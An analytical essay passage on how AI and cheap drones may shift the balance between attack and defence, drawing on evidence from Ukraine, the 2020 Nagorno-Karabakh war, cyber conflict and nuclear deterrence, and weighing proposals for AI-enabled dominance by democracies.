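Russia's war against Ukraine is the best available test, because both armies use huge numbers of drones. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, in *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, estimate that Ukraine made about four million drones and other robotic systems in 2025 and was on course to make five to six million in 2026. Drones cause 75 to 85 per cent of casualties in the "kill zone" along the front, where almost anything that moves is in danger. Ukrainian drones now strike targets 30 to 100 kilometres behind the front line as well.

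By autumn 2026 the Russian advance had nearly stopped. The October figures below come from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, and were published in Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026). The institute's November figures are from Smart and Pfarrer's *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (2026). The casualty figures are Ukrainian estimates of Russians killed or seriously wounded.

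| | October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground Russia took or consolidated | 140 sq km | 197 sq km |
| Net change in ground Russia held | −27 sq km | +20 sq km |
| Russian casualties | 54,400 | 68,104 |
| Casualties per sq km taken or consolidated | about 390 | about 350 |

These numbers are uncertain. Ukraine's General Staff has an interest in a high count, and the maps disagree. Kostenko (2026), in *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*, reports that Russia lost a net 88 square kilometres in November. But a gain of 20 square kilometres or a loss of 88 is tiny beside the roughly one-fifth of Ukraine that Russia holds. Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, judged it very likely that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas, the eastern region it most wants to take, had run out of strength.

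Saillofest (2026), in *Les pertes de l'armée russe ont doublé en un an*, found that Russian losses had doubled in a year, and that between January 2025 and November 2026 months with higher losses tended to bring smaller territorial gains. This fits Fearon's expectation but is weak evidence about the cause. Losses rose and gains shrank over the same period, which would produce the same correlation whatever caused each trend.

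The front also moves slowly for reasons other than drones. A Ukrainian offensive stalled against minefields, trenches and artillery in the summer of 2023, well before drones caused most of the casualties. Drones have made the dangerous strip along the front much deeper and supply much harder, but an attack on prepared positions would be slow and bloody even without them.

In February 2026 Ukraine attacked and retook 78 square miles (about 200 square kilometres) in five days, which Horowitz and colleagues attribute largely to its expanded drone operations. In the months around this advance, Ukrainian drones struck radars, jamming equipment and supply routes, which left Russian units short of information and forced them to spread out. SpaceX had also just cut off Starlink terminals that Russian troops were using without permission, so drones were not the only cause. Ukraine advanced at about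 40 square kilometres a day, roughly nine times the rate at which Russia took ground in October. This was still slower than in September 2022, when Ukrainian troops retook thousands of square kilometres in the Kharkiv region in under two weeks.

The lead in drones had passed from Ukraine to Russia shortly before. In December 2025, *Russia has learned from Ukraine and is now winning the drone war* (Kirichenko, 2025) argued that Russia had the advantage. Russia had also gained ground throughout that year. An essay the same month in War Room (2025), a US Army War College journal, argued that Ukraine's early lead had brought no decisive advantage because Russia built its own arsenal. Most likely, drones favour the defender when both sides have them in similar numbers and quality, and a temporary lead lets one side attack with some success until the other catches up.

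A defence advantage helps whichever state holds the ground now, even if it has only just seized it. Ukrainian drones stop Russian troops from advancing, but Russian drones also make it dangerous for Ukraine to retake its own land. This matters for the small, quick land seizures that Altman studied. If AI makes territory easier to hold than to take, a state that occupies an empty or lightly guarded place before the owner can react will be harder to remove. AI could therefore encourage such seizures while discouraging long invasions.

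Strong defence has not ended the war in Ukraine. Russian leaders did not get the quick victory they expected, but they have kept attacking despite record losses. Horowitz and colleagues doubt that Ukraine's improving weapons will make a settlement more likely while Vladimir Putin refuses to negotiate.

### Azerbaijan's victory in 2020

After Azerbaijan's war against Armenia, many commentators concluded that drones had made attacking easier. In 44 days, Azerbaijan recaptured much of the territory in and around Nagorno-Karabakh that Armenian forces had held since the 1990s. Its drones destroyed about 60 air defence systems early in the war.

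Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, asked why Azerbaijan's drones had done so well against Armenia when opponents in Libya and Syria had shot down the same kind. They attributed most of the drones' success to Armenian weaknesses. Most of Armenia's missile batteries were Soviet designs from the 1960s and 1970s, and some could not track small targets. Armenian troops also moved in large groups by daylight, without cover. Azerbaijan flew old Antonov biplanes by remote control as bait. When Armenian radars switched on to follow the biplanes, the radars revealed their positions and Azerbaijan destroyed them. Turkey supplied Azerbaijan with jamming equipment and experienced personnel.

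Later in the war, Armenia fielded newer air defences and Russian jammers, and the drones became less effective, but by then it was too late to save the rest of the defence.

Drones also did not replace infantry. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces took the town of Shusha, in the most important battle of the war, by marching for five days through forests and over cliffs and then fighting some 2,000 Armenians in the streets. Fog kept the drones from attacking armoured vehicles there. Azerbaijan was also much richer, with a military budget of $2.2 billion in 2020 against Armenia's $638 million, so it might have won without drones, though probably more slowly.

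Calcara and colleagues see drones as part of a long contest between hiding and finding, in which the side with better skills and equipment wins. Their evidence concerns large drones that weigh more than 600 kilograms and fly at medium altitude. But casualty figures from Ukraine suggest that small drones, which cost a few hundred dollars and which soldiers can launch by the thousand, have changed land warfare more than large ones have. The war also supports their argument, though, because both armies have repeatedly found ways to hide from each other's drones or jam them.

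### What AI adds to cheap drones

Most of this evidence is about cheap remote-controlled machines. A typical attack drone has a human pilot, who steers it into the target using a video feed. Cheap motors, cameras and radios made these drones possible, and they would work without modern AI.

So far AI has helped mostly when jamming breaks the link between pilot and drone. Horowitz and colleagues describe the TFL-1, a Ukrainian system that can continue an attack by itself after a person has chosen the target. The Hoover Institution notes that both armies have also gone back to guiding some drones through a long fibre-optic cable, which needs no AI and can't be jammed. The cable limits how far a drone can fly and can snag or break, so autonomy should be more valuable at long range.

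If autonomy makes jamming useless, attackers lose one of their best protections against drones. In the crossing example, they could no longer count on days when the drones don't work. AI could also let both armies use many more drones at once by removing the need for one pilot per drone. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model then suggests a dangerous period in which each side has enough drones to break through somewhere but not enough to guard everything.

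AI could help attackers most by replacing the people who make the crossing. If each vehicle has an 11 per cent chance of surviving, a commander must send about 28 to get three across. Few armies would accept losing 25 crews, but an army with many cheap robots might accept losing 25 of them. Attackers would still have to expose themselves, as Fearon argues, but this would matter much less.

AI may also help attackers gather their forces despite the threat from drones. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* argues that an army still has to gather its forces to take or defend a position, but that drones now make gathering deadly. Troops therefore have to approach in small groups, come together briefly and scatter again. Software that could coordinate hundreds of vehicles and drones to arrive at the same moment from different directions would make this easier. It would also help defenders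 counterattack.

Nobody has yet seen two armies fight mainly with autonomous machines. The most useful evidence from Ukraine would show whether autonomous drones hit similar targets more often than remote-controlled ones under the same jamming, and whether attacks led by ground robots gain more territory than attacks led by infantry. Until that evidence is available, the war is fairly good evidence that cheap precision weapons help defenders, but much weaker evidence that AI would. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, 2026) describes a war that has become less about territory than about which side adapts its technology faster. If so, any conclusion about whether attack or defence has the advantage may not hold for long.

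### Attacks on computer networks

AI may change cyberattacks sooner than it changes land warfare. Lohn (2025) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that everything in the cyber field is digital, so AI systems can practise against themselves and learn from the results.

An AI system that can break into a simulated network might still fail in a war, where the break-in would have to work at a particular time against an enemy that is watching for intruders and may have disconnected its most important systems from the internet.

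Defenders can also use AI to find and fix their own weaknesses. Garfinkel and Dafoe imagine an attacker and a defender searching with equal effort for ten hidden flaws in a system. If each finds two, the attacker will on average have found 1.6 that the defender missed. That number rises to 2.5 when each finds five, and falls to zero when each finds all ten. Better AI should therefore help attackers first and defenders later, if defenders can repair flaws faster than programmers create new ones. Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. He concluded that AI will strengthen some and weaken others, and that there is no single answer for the whole field.

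Fearon points out that a general who suspects an enemy is hiding in his networks can't be sure that his missiles will launch or his orders will arrive. If something fails, he may not know whether sabotage or an ordinary fault caused it. Large attacks require many systems to work together at a chosen moment, so this doubt should make leaders slower to begin one. Fearon considers it a mild force for peace if both sides are about equally exposed. If one state could clear every intruder from its own networks while shutting down its enemy's, the effect would be the opposite. Its conventional forces would have their best chance in the first days, before the enemy could restore its communications.

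## Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

However much AI strengthens an attacker's army, a nuclear-armed enemy could still destroy the attacker's cities. A state has a *secure second strike* if its nuclear forces can survive a surprise attack and retaliate. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even superintelligence is unlikely to take this ability away from a state that has prepared well. Others expect that a lead in superintelligence of a few years, or even a few months, would be enough to do so.

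### Strength without conquest

Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could do great harm to the enemy's civilians. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1960s that nuclear weapons remove this step, so a country that would lose every battle can still destroy its enemy's cities.

Fearon's example is North Korea. It has less than half of South Korea's population and 7 per cent of the United States', and its economy is tiny. Before nuclear weapons, it would have needed one great power as an ally to hold off another. Its nuclear weapons now make an invasion extremely dangerous. America's thousands of extra warheads do little to change that, and faster economic growth from AI would do little either. The example somewhat overstates the importance of nuclear weapons, because North Korea survived for half a century before its first nuclear test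 in 2006, when it had an alliance with China and enough artillery to devastate Seoul.

In the bargaining model, even a small chance of nuclear retaliation can deter a strong state. Suppose the state has a 95 per cent chance of winning a stake worth 100, and fighting would cost it 5. War is then worth 90 to it. If the weaker state could also inflict nuclear losses of 2,000, attacking is worthwhile only when the chance of retaliation is below 4.5 per cent.

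Fearon says that nuclear weapons turn an intense conflict between great powers from a wrestling match into an auction. A stronger wrestler can win even if he cares less about the prize. In the auction, states bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid. If each side would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, a state that values the stake at 50 will accept a risk of up to about 5 per cent to win it, while one that values it at 20 will accept only about 2 per cent, however good its army is. Kim Jong Un probably cares more about keeping power than the United States cares about removing him.

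AI could undo nuclear deterrence by giving a state either a *disarming first strike*, which destroys or disables all of a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them, or a nearly perfect defence against whatever the rival launches.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile silos stay in one place, so a secure second strike depends mostly on submarines and truck-mounted missiles. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, argues that AI can now track moving targets like these by combining data from satellites, drones and hacked phones. He compares this to the phone apps of American car insurers, which record where and how customers drive and can tell a parent from a teenager at the wheel. An intelligence agency could learn a missile crew's habits in a similar way.

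If a missile launcher's crew picks its routes at random, the launcher's past movements don't reveal its next stop. Fearon notes that even a superintelligence can't predict a general's decision if the general makes it by tossing a coin in private. The crew still has to hide the launcher from sensors.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that an attacker who finds a launcher must also pass its location to a weapon, which takes time to arrive. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 1,250 square kilometres after 30 minutes, roughly the flight time of an intercontinental missile, or about 140 square kilometres after ten minutes. AI could shorten the delay or steer the weapon in flight, but it would have to do so for every launcher in a large country at once. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied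 aircraft flew about 1,500 missions against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, and a later study for the US Air Force could not confirm that they had destroyed a single launcher. Sensors have improved greatly since then.

Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks most signals. *AI and International Security*, by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), describes an illustrative scenario in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. The field would then have advanced by a century by 2040, before the last of twelve new American missile submarines had gone on its first patrol. One possible route is a very sensitive magnetic detector that picks up a submarine's metal hull. AI has shown some promise in the search for materials that would make such detectors practical, but Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough, and they stress that AI's effect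 on science is uncertain.

Horowitz doubts that the oceans will become transparent. Underwater drones are small, have little power, and struggle to send messages through water. Watching even the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines must use would take a huge number of sensors. Fearon passes on a suggestion that, if navies solved these problems, the United States and Russia could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior and Lake Baikal, where enemy ships could not follow.

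### Why more data may not be enough

Edward Geist argues more generally in *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023) that no computer, however powerful, can be relied on to clear up the confusion of war. One of his two reasons, according to Lin's (2025) review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer*, is that sensors break and enemies plant false information. An AI system therefore needs a theory of which reports to ignore, and it can't get that theory from the same unreliable reports.

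The other reason is that extra data can make the calculation grow faster than anyone can add computing power. Suppose two satellites each photograph the same 20 trucks at different times. There are more than two billion billion ways to match the trucks in one picture with those in the other. Fast methods can find the best match between two sets of sightings, but computer scientists believe that no method can solve the general problem quickly in every case when there are three or more sets.

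Lin acknowledges that the hardest cases may rarely come up in practice, and that an approximate answer often takes far less computing than an exact one. Approximation is good enough for most battles, since a general who locates 95 of an enemy's 100 tanks will probably win. But an attacker who locates 95 of 100 nuclear launchers still faces the other five. The defender can also create hard cases on purpose, for instance by building decoys.

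Geist expects AI to be very good at this kind of deception. Another review of his book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025), describes "fog-of-war machines" that would combine false signals, radar deception and AI-generated fakes. Lin notes that the defender has an advantage here because it knows its own forces. It can test decoys in simulations, while the attacker has to plan without knowing which decoys it will meet. Earlier technologies also led to countermeasures. Air forces responded to radar by jamming it and flying bombers low, and designers responded to missile defences by putting several warheads on each missile.

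Several experts are less confident that ways of hiding nuclear weapons will keep up with ways of finding them. Lin quotes Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START arms treaty for the United States, as warning that mobile missiles and submarines may become vulnerable to widespread sensing and big-data analysis. James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, adds that an attacker might be able to destroy them with a conventional strike, which a leader may find easier to order than a nuclear one.

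### Destroying every weapon

Suppose a state has 100 nuclear targets that an attacker must destroy, and the attacker's chance against each is independent of the others.

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 0.01 |

In the earlier example, an attacker needed to keep the chance of retaliation below 4.5 per cent. With 100 targets, it would need a success rate of just over 99.95 per cent against each one. A submarine counts as one target here but can carry dozens of warheads.

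Small arsenals are much easier to destroy. An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of ten targets has about a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all. Fearon uses North Korea to show how much protection nuclear weapons give, but with its small arsenal, it would be one of the first states to lose that protection if AI made launchers easier to find.

In a real attack, many failures would have the same cause. Suppose the attacker has a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each target, but there is a one-in-five chance that the defender has a new kind of decoy that ruins the whole plan. That risk lowers the chance of complete success from 90 to 72 per cent, and even perfect weapons could not raise it above 80 per cent.

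Links between targets can also help the attacker. If all 100 depend on one communications network, a cyberattack with a 99 per cent chance of disabling it raises the attacker's chance of stopping them all from 37 to 99 per cent. But if the cyberattack fails, the attacker faces the whole arsenal.

The attacker would have trouble learning any of these percentages. Fearon contrasts a disarming strike with air traffic control, which runs every day, so its operators have many chances to find faults. Nobody can rehearse an attack on a rival's real nuclear forces. Even in ideal conditions, an attacker would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to be reasonably sure that a method works 99.9 per cent of the time. A state can practise tracking a rival's launchers in peacetime, but it won't know how many it has missed. AI could improve the simulations, but they would still contain the attacker's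 mistaken beliefs about the other side. Fearon thinks this uncertainty would deter nearly any leader, though it would not restrain one who trusted the machine's estimate.

### Disabling command systems

A cyberattack might stop a nuclear force from firing without the attacker having to find its weapons. Fearon proposes isolating weapons control systems from outside networks and protecting the remaining radio links with strong encryption and random codes printed on paper. He adds that cutting communications would work only temporarily, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the links came back. Britain's prime minister also writes letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed, so they might still retaliate if they lost contact with London.

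Malicious software inside the weapons could do more lasting damage. Stuxnet, which wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, reached computers that had no internet connection, probably on USB sticks. Keeping weapons off the internet therefore protects them only if people follow the rules and suppliers are trustworthy. Fearon admits he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run a nuclear force, though a country in that position would have many other problems.

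### Intercepting missiles

A missile defence that stops 99 per cent of warheads lets through an average of three out of 300. The current American system against long-range missiles has 44 interceptors and has hit its target in a little over half of its tests.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. If interceptors failed independently, even unreliable ones would be enough, since 20 that each work half the time would all miss only about one missile in a million. However, they may all miss for the same reason. A light balloon used as a decoy travels at the same speed in space as a heavy warhead, and if the defenders' sensors can't tell them apart, the defenders need enough interceptors for every balloon as well.

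Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when the defenders reported stopping 99 per cent of some 300 drones and missiles, more than half of them slow drones. In June 2025 Iran fired over 500 ballistic missiles, and Israel said it had intercepted 86 per cent of those it tried to stop. That saved many lives, but letting through 14 per cent of nuclear warheads would be a catastrophe.

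States can also design weapons to get around a defence. Fearon mentions hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered Russian torpedo meant to cross oceans. Russia appears to have developed Poseidon partly because the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences. Fearon suggests that a desperate state might even hide weapons inside an enemy's country in advance, as smugglers do with drugs. He cites Ukraine's attack of June 2025, in which drones hidden in trucks struck airfields deep inside Russia. That attack also slightly weakens his argument, because cheap drones damaged or destroyed nuclear-capable bombers that Russia had left in the open.

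Fearon considers first strikes and defences separately, but a state could combine them. If an attack has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, and a defence has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each survivor, the attacker has a 61 per cent chance of suffering no damage. With the attack alone, the chance would be less than 1 per cent. Attacking would still be a terrible gamble, but this explains why states worry about a rival's defences long before those defences are perfect.

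### Whether superintelligence would change the answer

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition suffered 292 deaths and Iraq 20,000 to 50,000, a disparity he attributes to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He thinks a similar gap would let the leading state find the quietest submarines and send in millions of mouse-sized drones to sabotage nuclear forces. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition had great trouble finding its Scud launchers, so a lead large enough to win a ground war in 100 hours may still be too small to disarm a nuclear state.

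*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is more cautious. It distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can overpower its rivals but not remove their nuclear deterrent, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it can do both. It says AI might bring about such a monopoly by making submarines easy to find, tracking mobile launchers or enabling a complete missile shield, or through inventions nobody has yet thought of.

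Much of the disagreement is about time. A new class of submarine takes well over a decade to design and build, so a defender could not replace its fleet in time if a rival's technology leapt ahead in months. But the rival would also need time to build sensors, drones and interceptors in enormous numbers. The defender could meanwhile take simpler steps that don't require AI, such as sending more submarines to sea, scattering its launchers, keeping some bombers in the air, using decoys and isolating its networks. The danger is greatest if robot factories can produce new weapons faster than a government can notice the threat and respond.

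Another, more basic objection to Fearon's confidence is that people may be as unable to judge whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state as gorillas are to work out how humans could defeat them. Rendall and colleagues quote the political scientists Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who write that a superintelligence would have powers people have "traditionally ascribed to gods".

Fearon replies that if a superintelligence could do anything, no one could plan for it or trust any government with it, including their own. He prefers to start from what it could not do, such as travel faster than light, predict a coin toss without the necessary information, or foresee every result of thousands of interacting events. These limits are real, but they leave plenty of room for surprises. A superintelligence might not need to predict where a submarine will go if it found a new way to detect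 submarines. The gorilla comparison is a good reason to doubt anyone who is certain that deterrence will survive superintelligence, but it is not evidence that deterrence will fail.

### What a partial advantage would change

AI could make nuclear war more likely without making a disarming strike reliable. In the auction example, a defence that cut the stronger state's losses from 1,000 to 300 would raise the risk it would accept from about 2 to about 6 per cent. The stronger state could then outbid the state that cared more about the stake, even though a nuclear war would still devastate both.

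The weaker state would probably respond by building more weapons. If it wants ten to survive an attack, it needs 20 if it expects half to survive, but 200 if AI lets its rival destroy 95 per cent. China had about 260 warheads in 2015 and about 600 in 2025, and many analysts attribute part of the increase to worries about American missile defences and precision weapons. Fearon warns that such a build-up could be dangerous as well as expensive.

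A state that doubts its forces would survive an attack may also plan to launch them as soon as it detects one, or let local commanders decide whether to launch. Either policy makes a mistaken launch more likely. Horowitz expects states with a secure second strike to be more careful about using AI in their nuclear forces, while states that feel vulnerable may automate more.

Fearon thinks a planned first strike outside a crisis is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. Suppose a state would lose 1,000 if its rival struck first but 700 if it struck first itself. It does better to wait unless it thinks the chance of an enemy strike is above 70 per cent. If AI lets it destroy more of the enemy's weapons, so that it would lose only 200 by striking first, it does better to attack once it puts that chance above 20 per cent. Its rival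 can make the same calculation, which gives each side more reason to fear the other.

A new AI capability could undermine deterrence even if it didn't work. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI. Horowitz adds that people often expect too much of a new technology at first. A leader who wrongly thought a rival could find all his country's submarines might act as rashly as one who was right.

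### What nuclear deterrence leaves open

A secure second strike protects a state's survival far better than it protects all of its territory and interests. A nuclear threat over a small loss is hard to believe, because the state could lose far more by carrying it out. Argentina seized the Falklands from nuclear-armed Britain, and India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025 although both have nuclear weapons. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops occupied part of Russia's Kursk region, and Russia spent months driving them out with conventional forces. Fearon accepts that AI could help states win limited fights of this kind.

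Most countries have no such protection. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and some thirty more have a nuclear-armed ally that has promised to defend them. For the other 150 or so, the strength of a neighbour's army still matters as much as it did before 1945. If AI makes that army much stronger, these states will have more reason to want nuclear weapons. Fearon thinks AGI might also make such weapons easier to build.

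## What a state might do if AI made it safe from attack

A state with a secure second strike can deter an attack but could still suffer terrible damage in a war. AI might one day let a state defeat any attack before it did serious harm. The effects would depend first on who had this protection. With a defence advantage, all states have it and none can easily conquer another. Under *defensive dominance*, one state or coalition has it but its rivals do not.

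In the table, states A and B each hold half of a stake worth 100. An attack normally causes each side losses worth 20, but a shield cuts A's losses to 5 because B can do little to hit back.

| Situation | Value to A of attacking | Value to B of attacking | Shares for A that neither would fight to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, attackers win half the time | 30 | 30 | 30–70% |
| Defence advantage for both, attackers win a fifth of the time | 0 | 0 | 0–100% |
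| Only A has a shield, and A wins half of its attacks | 45 | −20 | 45–100% |
| Only A has a shield, and A wins 90% of its attacks | 85 | −20 | 85–100% |

A shield alone doesn't make A attack, since A has 50 in peace and can expect 45 from war. But it makes attacking more tempting, because A gains from a war if its chance of winning is above 55 per cent, rather than above 70. If AI also makes A's army much stronger, as in the last row, A can demand at least 85. B would still do better to accept than to fight, provided it trusts A not to demand the rest later.

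### The case for a dominant coalition

The argument that dominance brings peace has three parts. B would lose by attacking, so it doesn't start a war. A doesn't have to fear a surprise attack, so it never needs to strike first in a crisis. Other countries would rather be under A's shield than outside it, so the protected group grows.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposed a plan of this kind in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Democracies would secure their supply of AI chips, deny them to adversaries and build powerful AI quickly. They would use it to gain military superiority and share its other benefits with countries that supported them. Their adversaries would eventually be better off if they "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits". Amodei called the hoped-for result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet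 Union collapsed.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who quotes the plan at length in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), calls it a suicide race. He expects China to race too, both sides to neglect safety, and both to lose control of the AI they build. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner starts from a similar fear but reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks a two-year lead would let the United States slow down when its AI became dangerous, but a two-month lead would not. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a deal, promising not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. He expects China would accept because it would have no better option.

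Aschenbrenner's own case against treaties weakens this plan. He expects that any early agreement to limit AI would collapse, because a few months' lead would be valuable enough to tempt each side to cheat. The United States would be similarly tempted to break a promise of noninterference, and by then no rival would be strong enough to punish it.

Amodei has since changed the emphasis of his plan more than its aim. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he still wanted democracies to gain the upper hand in powerful AI so that they could contain autocracies. He also wanted democracies' intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within, which a rival government could easily see as an attempt to overthrow it. But he ranked democracies second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among those he feared might abuse AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he described a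 coalition whose members would defend each other, share chips and keep full authority over their own affairs. He hoped the whole world would eventually join, but members would have to reject AI-powered repression, so China's leaders could join only by giving up some of the tools they use to stay in power.

Aschenbrenner now runs an AI hedge fund, which Fortune (2025) put at $1.5 billion, and does not seem to have revised his plan in public. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), finds that his forecasts about computing and energy have held up better than those about political coalitions. For example, American export controls are looser than he expected. But the American government shares his wish for a lead. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance", according to the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute.

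### When only the United States had the bomb

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. Some prominent people wanted it to exploit this advantage, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of nuclear weapons. President Truman did not do so, which is some evidence that a democracy with a weapon no other country has can choose not to exploit it.

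The American nuclear monopoly after World War II is weak evidence of how a state safe from attack would behave, because it fell far short of a complete defense. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948, and crews needed about two days to assemble each one. The Soviet army could probably have overrun much of Western Europe in the meantime. American leaders therefore had practical reasons for restraint that a state with a complete shield would not have.

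The monopoly also didn't make the Soviet Union give way. Soviet leaders tightened their hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for nearly a year from June 1948. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but the ones it sent could not carry atomic bombs. The United States ended the blockade by flying in food and coal, without firing on Soviet troops.

In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it offered in the Baruch Plan to destroy them once an international authority controlled all dangerous nuclear work and could inspect every country. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither would go first, because the other might then break its promise. Stalin had already made a Soviet bomb a top priority, and he got one about four years earlier than American intelligence thought most likely, partly because spies had passed him American designs.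 A state that dominates through AI might also find that its lead ends sooner than it expects.

### Why a shield can look like preparation for war

A defence against missiles can be more useful to an attacker than to the victim of an attack. Suppose two states have 1,000 nuclear warheads each, and one has a shield that can stop 100. If its rival strikes first with all its warheads, 900 get through. If the state with the shield strikes first and destroys 900 of its rival's warheads, the shield can stop the remaining 100.

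This was a large part of the reasoning behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defence, tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that a Soviet shield would force the United States to build more missiles. Kosygin was indignant, because he considered defence moral and attack immoral. Five years later the two governments agreed to defend no more than two sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site, and in 1974 they reduced the limit to one site. Each left nearly all of its cities exposed so that neither could expect to survive a war it started.

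The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, saying it needed protection against states such as North Korea. Vladimir Putin called this a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the withdrawal, though, Russia abandoned START II, a treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018 Putin presented the Poseidon torpedo and several other new nuclear weapons as an answer to American missile defences. The 44 American interceptors could stop fewer than 3 per cent of Russia's roughly 1,500 deployed strategic warheads even if every one worked, so Russia was preparing for defences the United States might build later. In 2025 Russia and China jointly condemned Golden Dome, a far larger American plan for missile defence, as destabilising.

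None of these disputes led to a war over the shield. The owner's rivals built new weapons instead, and they had decades to do so. If AI let a state finish a shield in a year or two, a rival might not have time to build weapons that could get past it, and could consider attacking before the shield was ready. An owner with peaceful intentions would have trouble reassuring the rival, since the interceptors would look the same whatever the owner planned.

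### American wars after 1991

After the Soviet collapse, Russia could still have destroyed American cities, but no state could match the American army, navy and air force or reliably protect an enemy of the United States from them. The political scientist Nuno Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011) uses this period as its main evidence that a world with one dominant power is not peaceful. By his count, the United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War. Those two decades made up less than a tenth of its history but more than a quarter of its time at war.

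Monteiro expects a dominant power to clash with weak states that reject the existing order. With no other great power to protect them, these states have a strong reason to seek nuclear weapons, which gives the dominant power a strong reason to attack before they get them. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely over weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had. Its attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 also fit the pattern, although by then China had become a serious rival. If the dominant power ignores a region, Monteiro expects the states there to fight each other more.

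The theory of *hegemonic stability* holds instead that one leading state can keep order among the others. William Wohlforth, a supporter of this view, argued in 1999 that America's lead was too large for any major power to challenge, and that this removed the rivalries that had caused the worst wars in history. The two world wars killed tens of millions of people, far more than any war Monteiro counts after 1991. Monteiro and Wohlforth can both be right, because dominance may prevent wars between great powers while allowing more attacks on weak states.

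It's also unclear how many of these attacks dominance caused. The United States fought in Korea and Vietnam when the Soviet Union was a powerful rival, and more than ten times as many Americans died in those two wars as in Iraq and Afghanistan. A rival that protects the target could increase American losses without preventing an intervention. American strength at home also didn't stop the terrorist attacks of September 2001, which led to the invasion of Afghanistan and made American leaders less willing to tolerate distant threats. AI that protected a country against missiles and armies might not stop terrorists, and the country's leaders might keep finding new threats to attack.

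The claim that other countries will join a dominant coalition has better support. NATO grew from 16 members in 1991 to 32 in 2024, and most of the new members joined mainly for protection against Russia. Russia has not invaded any of them, but it has invaded Georgia and Ukraine, which were not members. Scholars disagree about how much NATO's growth contributed to these wars, but they agree that countries outside an alliance can be in danger while it protects its members.

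AI might spread more easily than nuclear weapons, because a rival can steal or copy software. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world, as he says it did with nuclear weapons. If a state kept building forbidden AI, the dominant power would have to use force or accept losing its advantage. A plan for peace through dominance could therefore produce more wars like the one in Iraq.

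### How a dominant state could make restraint believable

China would have less reason to fear American dominance if it knew that the United States would leave it alone. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest look for ways the United States could make a promise to do so believable. They use "restraint" to mean only that the United States would not threaten a rival's survival as an independent state, even if AI made it easy to do so.

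Suppose a rival would lose 80 if the United States ended its independence, and each side would lose 20 in a preventive war now. The rival does better to attack if it thinks the chance of losing its independence is above 25 per cent. If it is certain that the United States will soon be dominant, it will hold back only if it thinks the chance of American aggression is below 25 per cent. If it sees only an even chance of American dominance, it will hold back unless it thinks the chance that a dominant United States would be aggressive is above 50 per cent.

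Patell and Guest therefore think restraint would be hardest to demonstrate if everyone was sure of American dominance, and much easier in the uncertain conditions that are more likely in practice. The reassurance also might not have to last for ever, since a rival that expects to catch up in ten years needs to trust the United States only until then.

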